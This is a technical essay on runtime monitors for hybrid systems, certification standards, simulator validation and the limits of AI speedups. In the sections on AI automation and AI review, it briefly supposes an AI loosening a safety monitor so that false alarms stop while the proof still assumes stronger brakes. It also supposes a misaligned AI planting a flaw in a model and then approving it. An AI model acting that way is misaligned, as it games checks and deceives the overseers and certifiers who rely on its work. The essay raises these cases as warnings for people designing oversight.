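A car makes far more stops in ordinary use than any team can arrange on a test track, and each stop can be used to check whether the brakes are as strong as the model assumes. A runtime monitor runs this check automatically, many times a second. It can detect that the model is wrong under current conditions, ideally while there is still time to act, but it can't establish in advance that the model is right.

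### From a proof to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether what the system has just done is possible under the model. Monitoring the safety property x ≤ m instead would raise the alarm only after the car had crashed. The invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x) fails earlier, but by then the car can't stop in time with the braking that the proof assumed.

The dL formula ⟨α⟩S means that S is true after at least one run of α, whereas [α]S means that S is true after every run. ModelPlex uses ⟨α⟩S, where S is the condition that the state matches the latest measurements. The resulting formula is true exactly when some run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one.

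The formula still contains differential equations and open choices, so a car's computer couldn't evaluate it quickly. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it in advance, with a proof for each step, until only arithmetic is left. Take a car that brakes at some steady rate d of at least 5 m/s². The formula first states that such a d exists and explains the new speed and position. Eliminating d leaves three conditions, where t is the time since the last reading and ⁺ marks the new values:

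- v⁺ ≤ v − 5t
- x⁺ = x + t(v + v⁺)/2
- v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1

If the car was travelling at 20 m/s, its speed 0.1 seconds later must be at most 19.5 m/s. A reading of 19.6 m/s violates the first condition, so the car's behaviour does not match the model. The mismatch would be much harder to detect from the car's position, because in 0.1 seconds a car with b = 5 covers 1.975 metres and a car with b = 4 covers 1.980 metres, a difference of five millimetres.

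The proofs matter because it is easy to make mistakes when writing a monitor by hand. For example, a model might reset its clock with "t := 0" before each stretch of motion. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a programmer could be tempted to copy this into the monitor as t = 0, although the measured t is the time since the reset.

### Blocking a command and reacting to the road

ModelPlex produces separate monitors for the software and the physical world. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the engine or the brakes. Suppose an unverified neural network drives the car at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle, and requests acceleration. The rule proved earlier allows acceleration at that speed only from 54.35 metres or more. The monitor discards the request before it can affect the car and hands control to a fallback controller, a simple program that the team has proved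 safe in the model. In this case, the fallback controller brakes.

The three conditions above form a model monitor, which checks what the car did, so it can react only afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a recovery theorem for each monitor. After a bad command, the fallback preserves the invariant, provided the car then moves as the model predicts. The theorem for bad physical behaviour applies only if the fallback takes over at the start of the step in which the car deviated, before any reading could have revealed the problem. It also assumes that the car follows the model from then on, which isn't true on a wet road.

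### An alarm that comes too late

Suppose the car starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, as the theorem with b = 5 allows, but the road is wet and the true b is 4. The monitor raises the alarm after 0.1 seconds. The car is then travelling at 19.6 m/s with 38.02 metres left, and would need a deceleration of 5.05 m/s² to stop in time. The fallback can't brake harder than the road permits, so the car hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

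An early alarm helps if the fallback can brake harder than the car is already braking. Suppose the road is dry but the brake pads are worn, so that b is again 4, and the car starts braking at 45 metres. It also has an emergency brake that raises the deceleration to 4.5. If this brake engages when the monitor raises its alarm, the car stops within 42.7 of the remaining 43.0 metres. The invariant is violated only after the car has covered 25 metres. If the emergency brake engages only then, the car hits the obstacle at 16 km/h.

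ModelPlex also includes a prediction monitor. The team sets a limit on how far the real system may deviate from the model, and before a command takes effect, the monitor checks that the invariant will still hold at the next reading even with the worst permitted deviation. If the team allows for braking as weak as b = 4 instead of the modelled b = 5, the monitor intervenes when the car is travelling at 20 m/s with less than 40.4 metres left. That is 40 centimetres more than the car needs at b = 5, which covers a tenth of a second of weaker braking. If the brakes stay weak until the car stops, the fallback needs 50 metres.

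With a margin that large, the team might as well prove the theorem for b ≥ 4. The monitor saves distance only if it detects weak braking before the car needs to brake hard, for example when the driver slows down for a bend a kilometre earlier. The software could then use the 50-metre rule for the rest of the trip, and the 40-metre rule on days when the brakes are good. This works better for worn pads than for wet roads, because gentle braking may not reveal how little grip the road offers for a hard stop.

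### Imperfect sensors

Real speed readings contain errors. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer assume that each reading is within a known distance of the true value. The monitor then checks whether some pair of possible true values, one for each reading, fits the model. If the speedometer is accurate to within 0.1 m/s, readings of 20 and 19.6 could come from true speeds of 20.1 and 19.5. That drop of 0.6 would fit the model, so the monitor no longer raises an alarm.

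The car with b = 4 could continue like this until it crashes, because its readings fall by about 0.4 each time, and with this speedometer any fall of 0.3 or more is compatible with the model. To detect such a gradual deviation, Mitsch and Platzer add a running estimate of the range that contains the true value, which each new reading can narrow. The car's shortfall then grows by 0.1 m/s with each reading. This monitor would raise the alarm after five readings at the latest, by which time the car has travelled 9.5 metres instead of two.

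The same approach covers quantities that no sensor measures. For example, the force at the brake disc may differ from the force that the software commanded, so the monitor checks whether any permitted force would explain the change in speed. This requires a stronger proof. The monitor accepts readings that have even one possible explanation, so the controller must be safe for every true value that the readings allow.

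A monitor can miss an error if it relies on a single sensor. When a wheel locks on a wet road, a sensor that measures the wheel's rotation reports rapid braking while the car keeps sliding. If the monitor calculates both speed and position from that sensor, the two values agree and it detects no error. A second, independent sensor can expose the problem. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes RTLola, a language for writing such checks. An aircraft's monitor might compare the altitude from a sonic altimeter with the altitude calculated from air pressure, or check that the barometer delivers between 9 and 11 readings per second.

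### False alarms

A monitor derived from an exact model raises many false alarms, because no real system matches one exactly. The bouncing ball is an extreme case, since Platzer notes that a real ball violates the monitors derived from his model even though it is in no danger of rising above its starting height. The braking car avoids this problem because its model specifies braking of "at least 5", so unusually good brakes don't trigger an alarm.

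In Mitsch and Platzer's simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, the monitor for a train passed 98% of the steps it should have passed, and the monitor for a water tank passed 93%. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% would mean an unnecessary alarm every five seconds on average. If each alarm made a car brake hard on a motorway, the monitor could cause accidents.

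One remedy is to wait for more evidence. In Schwenger's example, the monitor reacts only after two speed measurements disagree three times in a row. At ten readings a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers four metres between the first disagreement and the third. Another remedy is to allow for more disturbance in the model, which usually means larger safety margins too.

### What the guarantee covers

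If every check since the start has passed, Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees that the safety property holds at the latest reading. It depends on these assumptions:

- The team has proved A → [α\*]S, and A was true when the car set off.
- The readings are exact, or their errors stay within limits that the proof allows for.
- Quantities that the model treats as constant, such as the obstacle's position, do stay constant. The monitor can check this too if a sensor measures them.
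- The computer evaluates the formula correctly and on time.

The guarantee applies only at the moments when the sensors take readings. To extend it to the time between readings, the team needs a limit on how far the car can deviate from the model, since otherwise the car could do anything in that time. Passing one check also does not guarantee passing the next.

A proof can support the last assumption on the list. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three proof programs to carry the guarantee from the hybrid model to the monitor's machine code. Such a chain has to account for rounding, because the formulas are about exact real numbers and a processor can store only some of them. Mitsch and Platzer represent each number by a lower and an upper bound. A check passes only if it holds for every value in that range, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation.

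### Trials on robots

The VeriPhy team ran its monitors on an ordinary commercial robot. According to *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), a follow-up by largely the same researchers, this robot moved slowly in a straight line, and its software set the speed directly. The trial showed that the whole chain, from the proof to the machine code, could work on real hardware, but it was a weak test of whether alarms come early enough. At 1 m/s, a robot with b = 4 needs 12.5 centimetres to stop and one with b = 5 needs 10, so a late alarm matters very little.

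In the follow-up, Bohrer and colleagues modelled a robot that accelerates and follows waypoints along curves, and proved that it obeys speed limits and makes progress towards its goal. They tested this version in simulation. They note that the guarantees may not hold if sensors or actuators are faulty, if physical behaviour falls outside the model, or if the planned route is unsafe.

More recent projects apply the same combination of proof and monitoring to existing software. The 2026 study of Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles, pairs a model in KeYmaera X with runtime monitoring. *From Timed Automata to Go* takes a similar approach with timing models verified in UPPAAL, partly so that the generated programs can work alongside older, unverified ones. A monitor on Lützow and colleagues' brake bench could have reported the altered pressure controller during the first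 stop, because the pressure left the model's range within 0.4 seconds.

### Can monitoring replace an accurate model?

Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that a world model needn't be perfect, because a monitor can look for signs that the model is wrong and switch the system to a safe mode. Mitsch and Platzer make the related claim that ModelPlex lets engineers use simpler models and keep strong guarantees.

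Suppose a monitor and its fallback made 99 of every 100 model errors harmless, whatever had happened before. With ε at one in a million, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ after a million steps would rise from 37% to 99%. The team would need evidence for the 99 in 100, and could collect some by testing the car with worn brake pads, leaking brake lines and wet roads, and counting how often the fallback stops it in time.

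The argument is strongest for a system like a freight train. Its brakes usually weaken gradually, the driver uses them long before an emergency, and a stationary train is normally safe. An aircraft, however, can't stop in mid-air, and in the slow approach that Jeannin and colleagues found, it has no safe manoeuvre left by the time the pilot can respond to a second advisory.

Monitoring also fails when the harm is sudden or can't be undone. If a brake line bursts 30 metres from an obstacle, the first abnormal reading comes too late for the vehicle to stop. An insulin pump can stop pumping when the patient's blood sugar falls faster than the model predicts, but it can't remove the insulin it has already delivered. Similarly, an AI system can't undo the publication of dangerous information. A controller monitor could block the publication beforehand, but only if the model correctly predicts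 that it would be dangerous. A model monitor would detect an incorrect prediction only after publication. The model therefore has to be accurate before the system takes an irreversible action.

A monitor also can't detect problems with anything its model leaves out. A monitor based on a model of the brakes would have reported no problem when the driving software overlooked the pedestrian dummy on the test track.

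### What AI can automate

KeYmaera X already derives monitors automatically without a language model, so AI can help more with the work around this step. Safe control rules like those that GPT-5 found for Kabra and colleagues can serve as controller monitors or fallbacks. Language models could also translate English requirements into RTLola specifications. According to Schwenger, engineers test such specifications by marking when an alarm should sound in recorded runs and comparing these marks with the monitor's output. RTLola's interpreter takes about 1.5 microseconds per event, so an AI system could try many drafts on the same recordings.

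The team also needs evidence that recordings can't supply. It has to measure the speedometer's error in rain and vibration, the delay between an alarm and full braking, and the strength of the fallback's brakes when the main brakes are failing. It also needs many hours of ordinary driving to learn how often false alarms occur.

An AI system told to reduce false alarms could loosen the monitor. If it changes "at least 5" to "at least 4" in the monitor alone, the alarms on wet roads stop, but the proof still assumes 5. It is safer to change the model, then have KeYmaera X recheck the proof and derive the monitor again. This also stops the false alarms, but the car has to start braking at 50 metres instead of 40.

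## Expert knowledge, independent review and certification

Changing "at least 5" to "at least 4" in the braking model takes a few seconds, and KeYmaera X can check the new proof. But the proof doesn't show that 4 is low enough for a loaded car on wet leaves. A mechanic or test driver might know whether it is, or would at least think to ask about those conditions.

### What experts know that documents leave out

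In some insulin pumps, a controller sets the dose using glucose readings from a sensor under the skin. The manuals describe how the parts work when used correctly, but specialists also know how they fail. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists problems that researchers simulate before trials in patients' homes, including missing sensor data, meals that the patient doesn't announce to the controller, and wrong estimates of the carbohydrate in a meal. A modeller who had read only the manual would probably assume that patients announce every meal.

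Specialists also know which readings are misleading. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. In *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) warn that consecutive sensor errors are related, so adding independent random noise to each simulated reading makes tests unrealistic. Independent errors mostly cancel out, but a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction ten times in a row, and the controller may give too much insulin the whole time.

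A project called SAILS collected this kind of knowledge about pharmaceutical supply chains. The software company HASH runs it with funding from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reports that the team had interviewed more than 35 practitioners by the end of April 2025. Over the whole year, the team held over 100 interviews with more than 80 people at more than 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. That year, the team also worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn supply-chain processes into mathematical models.

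The interviews showed that the companies' planning systems often store nominal production rates, yields and transport times that are far from the real ones. Planners know about many of these errors and correct for them by hand. They also adjust forecasts that are always biased in certain markets, discount data distorted by COVID, and allow for tariffs that are not yet in the system. A modeller who copied the stored numbers would therefore get an inaccurate model of the factory.

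Other constraints are legal. Two packs of a medicine can be chemically identical, but a company often can't send one country's packs to another because the approvals and labels differ. A model that treats the packs as interchangeable would resolve shortages with shipments the company can't make.

The team still has to test what experts say in interviews. If a planner says that a supplier is usually two days late, the delivery records should show it. HASH left the validation of its most promising applications to pilots in 2026. It also sells the platform such models would run on, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Its interviews are good evidence that experts know things their systems don't record, but they don't show that models with this knowledge predict better.

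### What people must check once proofs are cheap

Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully. In the ACAS X work, for example, KeYmaera X has checked the long proofs so that people don't have to read them, but someone still has to read the half-page of assumptions about pilots, intruders and sensors.

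Ammann points out that a regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. For example, a vendor could submit a correct proof about an older version of the software.

Specifications can contain simple drafting errors. HASH lists the key requirements for a system that advises companies where to add or close factories. One of them reads "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." The word "not" is missing before "made", so a system that met this requirement literally would have to waste money. Human readers understand what HASH meant, which is probably why nobody corrected it.

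Another of HASH's requirements has a flaw that is harder to see. A system that manages refrigerated shipments must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a medicine getting too warm or too cold. Suppose a hospital will run out of a medicine in two days. The normal route takes three days with a 1% risk of spoiling the shipment, and a flight takes one day with a 2% risk. The system could not recommend the flight, although a pharmacist would almost certainly choose it.

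Ammann wants researchers to develop tools that help people find such problems. The thesis describes aims, not results, but it is fairly clear how some of the tools could work:

- Counterexamples. A program searches for behaviour that meets the specification but that a person would reject. If the specification for an insulin pump is "glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl", the program might return a pump that never delivers insulin.
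- Hidden assumptions. A program lets each constant in the model vary and sees which proofs fail. If the obstacle can move, the braking proof fails, which tells the reviewer that the theorem covers parked cars but not cars backing out of a driveway.
- Provenance. Each number links to its origin. A reviewer who clicks on b ≥ 2.85 would find six wet stops, one set of tyres, and the name of the person who assumed a bell curve.

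Recording the provenance of an AI system's recommendations could save a lot of work. HASH found that people often redo the analysis by hand when they can't trace how the system reached a recommendation, even if the system's error rate is low.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how many errors reviewers catch in AI-written models of physical systems, with or without such tools. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that some Simulink models scored zero even though experts considered them close matches to a reference. Researchers could test this directly with few resources by planting known errors in a model and counting the errors that engineers find with and without the tools.

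### A simulator in place of animal trials

Developers must convince the regulator that a new insulin controller is reasonably safe before testing it on people, and this used to require animal trials. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those trials. In April, it allowed a clinical trial of a controller on the basis of simulations alone. The simulator has no safety proof, but its acceptance shows what a regulator requires before a model can replace physical evidence.

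In the simulator that Kovatchev and colleagues describe, equations with 26 adjustable parameters track glucose through the stomach, gut, blood and tissues, and insulin through the skin, liver and blood. Different parameter values give 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Two further models reproduce the errors of commercial glucose sensors and how pumps deliver insulin. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that hundreds of varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals does.

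The simulator can also model accidents that would be unethical to test on people. In one test, a pump jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir, more than six days' supply for the average virtual adult. In a patient who is very sensitive to insulin, glucose falls from 110 to 70 mg/dl, the bottom of the target range, in 37.5 minutes. In a patient with very low sensitivity, the same drop takes over two hours. An alarm that sounds after an hour would therefore be too late for the first patient.

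The developers compared the simulator with several kinds of clinical data:

- how much a dose of insulin lowers glucose in different children and adults
- glucose records of children with diabetes from a clinical trial
- records of adults whose glucose doctors had deliberately lowered
- the errors of 56 sensors worn by 28 patients

The sensor model reproduced real errors well. About 69% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dl, and the two distributions did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

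The virtual patients had a weaker basis. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that in 2008 reliable parameter distributions existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers assumed that the parameters vary in the same way among people with diabetes, and changed some of the averages. They changed the averages again to create virtual children and adolescents. The first simulator also left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, because nobody had measured them well enough.

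The FDA allowed the simulator to replace only animal trials, and only for certain preclinical tests of insulin controllers. Kovatchev and colleagues state that it was no substitute for clinical trials. They also considered it premature to call the simulator "FDA-approved" and preferred "accepted". Later papers often drop this distinction. For example, *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* calls it the only FDA-approved simulator of its kind. The simulator also doesn't model physical activity, as that paper notes, and this is a serious gap for patients who exercise.

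The clinical trials revealed a more dangerous error. By June 2009, the University of Virginia had reported successful tests of a controller on 20 patients in the United States, Italy and France. But as more trials followed, patients had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients did, according to Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. The simulator had therefore understated a serious risk, since very low glucose can cause seizures and death.

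Part of the problem was one equation. In 2008, the rate at which insulin-sensitive tissues took up glucose was, in simplified notation:

uptake = (c₀ + c₁X) × G / (K + G)

Here G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the effect of insulin, and the other letters are constants. Experiments had shown that insulin acts more strongly when glucose is low, which this equation can't reproduce. In the 2013 version, the developers replaced c₁X with c₁X(1 + r × risk). The risk term is zero at the patient's usual blood glucose or above, grows as glucose falls, and stays constant below 60 mg/dl. The same dose of insulin can therefore lower a virtual patient's glucose further than in the earlier version. Dalla Man and colleagues tested the new term on 32 patients whose glucose had been lowered to 50 mg/dl. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and rules for discarding virtual patients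 with implausible parameters.

Until 2018, the UVA/Padova simulator produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added insulin sensitivity that varies over the day, which extended the simulator's operating domain from one meal to a whole day. One study behind this change had only 20 patients. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues note in *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity* that these patients' sensitivity was lower at breakfast, but the difference was not statistically significant.

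By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 version, and 63 journal papers reported results from it. Papers that used the same equation for low glucose would all share its error, so they don't count as independent support for it. Outsiders also couldn't easily inspect the program. Erlbeck, whose research group in Trondheim wrote its own version, explains that users of the commercial simulator don't know how it works inside.

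### What the standards require

When the FDA accepted the simulator, engineers had no standard for such decisions. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one ten years later, in 2018: V&V 40, which covers computational models for medical devices. A team using V&V 40 first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, which is the exact role the model will play in answering that question. The team then assesses the risk of relying on the model, based on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk requires stronger evidence to support the model's use.

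The decision on the April 2008 trial rested entirely on the simulator, but the harm from a wrong decision was limited because staff could watch the patients and intervene. If a company used the same simulator as its only evidence for a pump worn at night with no one watching, the risk would be far higher, and the 2008 comparisons would not be enough. V&V 40 leaves it to the team to set and defend the required accuracy. The FDA's November 2023 guidance on simulation in device applications takes a similar approach but excludes models based purely on statistics or machine learning.

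NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The accident board estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of the pieces used to test the model. The first edition, from 2008, rates eight aspects of a simulation from 0 to 4, including validation, the source of the inputs and the qualifications of the people involved. Decision-makers must receive these ratings with the result, along with a warning if the model was used outside its limits. The current edition, 7009B, dates from 2024.

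DO-178C, an aircraft software standard published in 2011 by the aviation standards body RTCA, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Thirty of them require independence, which for verification means that the checking is done by someone other than the developer or by a tool that does an equivalent job. If nobody checks the tool's output, the developers must also qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that purpose.

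This rule fits AI-written proofs quite well. Developers can use an unqualified language model to write a proof, as long as a qualified checker verifies it. If they instead used the model to determine whether the software meets its requirements, they would have to qualify the model, and it is hard to see how they could do that today.

The formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets a proof replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must describe and justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real computer. Following either document does not show that a model of the aircraft is accurate, because both start from requirements that system engineers have already written. Evidence of the model's accuracy has to come from elsewhere, as it did from flight tests for ACAS X.

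DO-178C, DO-333 and V&V 40 are older than AI systems that can write a whole model. The closest newer guidance is the FDA's January 2025 draft on using AI to support decisions about drugs. It uses the same ideas as V&V 40, including context of use and model risk. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only helps write an application. An AI system that drafts a simulation does not fit clearly into either category, since a wrong equation in the draft can change the evidence.

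### An AI modeller and an AI reviewer

A single AI system can draft a model, translate it into plain English for a pharmacist, and question every assumption in it. It can also read every maintenance report, which no human reviewer has time to do. But suppose an AI modeller omits an important effect from 10% of its models. A reviewer who catches 80% of these omissions lowers the rate to 2%. A reviewer with the same training as the modeller might miss 80% of them, for the same reason the modeller did, and lower the rate only to 8%.

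Shared blind spots also make it harder to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, including eight of the same ones. The second reviewer found two thirds of the errors the first one found. If they worked independently, the second probably found about two thirds of all errors, so there are about 15 in total. Together they have found 14, which leaves about one. If there are also ten errors that neither could notice, because both learned from textbooks that omit the same effect, the counts and the estimate stay the same, but about 11 errors remain.

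There is evidence that AI systems share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study did not test formal modelling, but its results suggest that an AI reviewer from another company is less independent than it seems.

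AI review can be useful without being perfectly independent, since human reviewers share errors too, as the diabetes simulator shows. Whether the AI reviewer reports a fault or finds none matters more than its independence. If it objects that the braking model has no delay, the team can test the objection by braking from 10 m/s, even if the same language model wrote the equations. If it reports no problems, the team has nothing to test, and the report's value depends entirely on how likely the reviewer was to notice a problem. A certifier therefore shouldn't count AI approval as an independent review.

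Ammann acknowledges that AI's usefulness for formal methods still depends on how reliable and aligned it is. A misaligned system could write a flaw into a model and then approve it. A sound checker would still reject a false proof, but the system could choose an assumption that lets the flawed model pass.

A team can make AI review more independent by giving the modeller and the reviewer different information. The modeller might work from the design documents, while the reviewer works from accident reports, repair records and interviews with drivers and does not see the modeller's reasoning. The reviewer could also build its own model, so that the team can investigate where the two models' predictions differ. A named expert should decide whether to accept each assumption that no measurement supports.

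The team can test how good the reviewer is by planting errors. If the reviewer finds 45 out of 50, the team has some reason to trust it with errors of the same kinds. But someone has to think of an error before planting it. In 2008, none of the simulator's developers would have planted the wrong equation, because they believed it was right.

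## How much faster the whole project becomes

An AI system can raise questions about a braking model's assumptions within minutes, but answering one of them with braking tests from 10 m/s still requires a car, a track and a driver. The speedup for the whole project depends on how much of the work is done at a desk, where AI can make it faster.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts a number on this. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s years and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

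1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the speedup would be only 1/0.4 = 2.5.

### An illustrative project

The table applies the formula to a braking-car project that takes 100 weeks without AI. The number of weeks for each step is illustrative, not measured. AI makes the desk work ten times as fast and leaves the other work unchanged.

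| Step | Desk work (weeks) | Other work (weeks) | Total with AI (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0 | 5, meetings about dangers and limits | 5.0 |
| Equations | 18 | 2, interviews with mechanics | 3.8 |
| Parameters | 5 | 10, test stops | 10.5 |
| Proof | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Comparison with measurements | 8 | 12, further test stops | 12.8 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3, ordinary driving to count false alarms | 3.5 |
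| Review | 4 | 8, outside experts | 8.4 |
| Whole project | 60 | 40 | 46.0 |

Driving takes 25 weeks with or without AI, so its share of the project grows from a quarter to more than half when AI speeds up the desk work. A better AI system that made the desk work a hundred times as fast, instead of ten, would save another 5.4 weeks, while halving the driving time would save 12.5 weeks.

Some steps may speed up more than tenfold. GPT-5 found the coolant proof in 47 minutes instead of three working days, about 30 times as fast as the expert. At that speed, the proof in the table would take less than a week instead of two, but the whole project would still take 44.7 weeks.

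The share p matters much more, and it probably varies a lot between projects. For an insulin controller that needs clinical trials, p might be 0.3, and a tenfold speedup of the desk work would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. For a team that proves properties of software alone, p might be 0.9, and the same speedup would make the project 5.3 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If one engineer works on the proof while others are at the track, finishing the proof early saves that engineer time but may not make the project finish any sooner.

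### More designs or fewer tests

The limit of 2.5 holds only if the other 40 weeks stay the same, and faster modelling could lengthen or shorten them. If modelling a new brake takes days instead of months, the company may want to try three brake designs instead of one. Three rounds of driving take 75 weeks, so the project would take at least 96 weeks, almost as long as before AI, though the company would have three designs to choose from. Comparing several models of the same brake takes much less time, because the team can check all of them against the same recorded stops.

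Better planning could shorten the driving instead. Suppose simulations show which speeds and loads are most likely to reveal an error in the model, so the team needs only half as many stops. The project then takes 33.5 weeks, about a third of the original time, which is better than the supposed limit.

If AI makes proofs easier to produce, people may also start projects that they otherwise wouldn't. According to Ammann, verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or around 340 lines per person per year. Few companies would put that much work into verifying their brake software. Amdahl's law can't describe the gain from a project that would not have happened without AI.

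### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Chemists and materials scientists are already automating their experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a drug-discovery system called Eve established this design, and later laboratories have used it for catalysts, materials and proteins.

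*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the next experiment. In words, each possible experiment gets a score:

expected benefit + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The constants η, λ and κ weight the terms, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score. For the braking car, a stop from either 10 or 30 m/s could help show whether the brakes have a delay. The stop from 30 m/s would probably give more information, because the two models' predictions are further apart at that speed, but it needs a longer track and is more dangerous.

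*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much labs gain when a program chooses the experiments, using two measures. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two strategies need to reach the same goal. If random choice takes 120 experiments to find a good enough catalyst and the program takes 40, the factor is 3. The enhancement factor compares how good the results are after the same number of experiments.

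Reported enhancement factors differ more than a hundredfold, but they consistently peak at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension (a quantity the experimenter can vary). For a brake tested at different speeds, loads and temperatures, that would be 30 to 60 stops. A likely reason for the peak is that the program has too little data at the start to choose experiments well, while after very many experiments even random choice finds a good result.

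Laboratories can also save time by running experiments side by side. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how Sargent and colleagues tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Their chemists could inspect and edit the curves that the learning program used to judge a catalyst, so the program also used their knowledge of the reaction.

In one of the field's best-known results, the developers of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted. According to Chemistry World, the lab ran by itself for 17 days, at 21 experiments a day, but outside researchers later concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

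The difficulty was identifying the products. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern. A pattern that seems to belong to a new material can also come from a mixture of two different crystal structures. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge the concerns about whether the compounds were correctly identified and whether they were new. According to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, the developers inspected the patterns by hand and found that 12% of the identifications were wrong. Their January 2026 correction reduced the claim to 36 compounds.

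If those 36 stand, the robots made most of what the developers claimed, and the automated synthesis worked better than the checking. The experiments took 17 days, but the correction came more than two years after the paper. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, still expects a lot from such laboratories. "I don't think people know what's about to hit them," he says in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* He may be right about the number of experiments, but running them faster doesn't help much if people still need months to find out what the robots made.

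Vehicle tests would probably gain less from this kind of automation. The team with the pedestrian dummy already completed about 25 runs in half a day after setting up the equipment. Robots could replace some of the eight people and keep working at night. But a brake disc would still take days to corrode, and running 30 tests at once would require a separate car for each.

The purpose of the tests differs too. A laboratory searching for a good catalyst can ignore most of the alternatives once it has found one, but a safety team needs to know how often the car fails, including under conditions that nobody would choose. The team should also use the same programs to look for the longest stops. But if a program picked a stop because it looked dangerous, the team can't count it among the 300 failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate below 1% without correcting for the selection, as importance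 sampling does.

### Eleven times the code, 30% more releases

Programmers have used AI tools long enough for economists to measure what happens to finished products when one step gets much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

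They looked at three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unsupervised. Together, these tools raised the number of commits (sets of related code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, but the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

The 180% rise in commits includes unsupervised agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, and developers changed nearly 11 times as many lines of code. By Amdahl's law, one would expect 30% more releases if writing code had been about a quarter of the work behind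 a release.

Some of the rise in coding may not be due to AI, since people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the programmer.

They also model how a gain in one step carries over to the next. If AI multiplies the output of one step by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next step, the output of the next step grows by a factor of:

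(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly a step depends on the previous step's output, and ρ reflects how well more of that output can make up for limited human effort. With ρ = −1, this is Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software corresponds to ρ = −3. With that value and θ = 0.6, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output by only 36%, compared with 150% under Amdahl's law.

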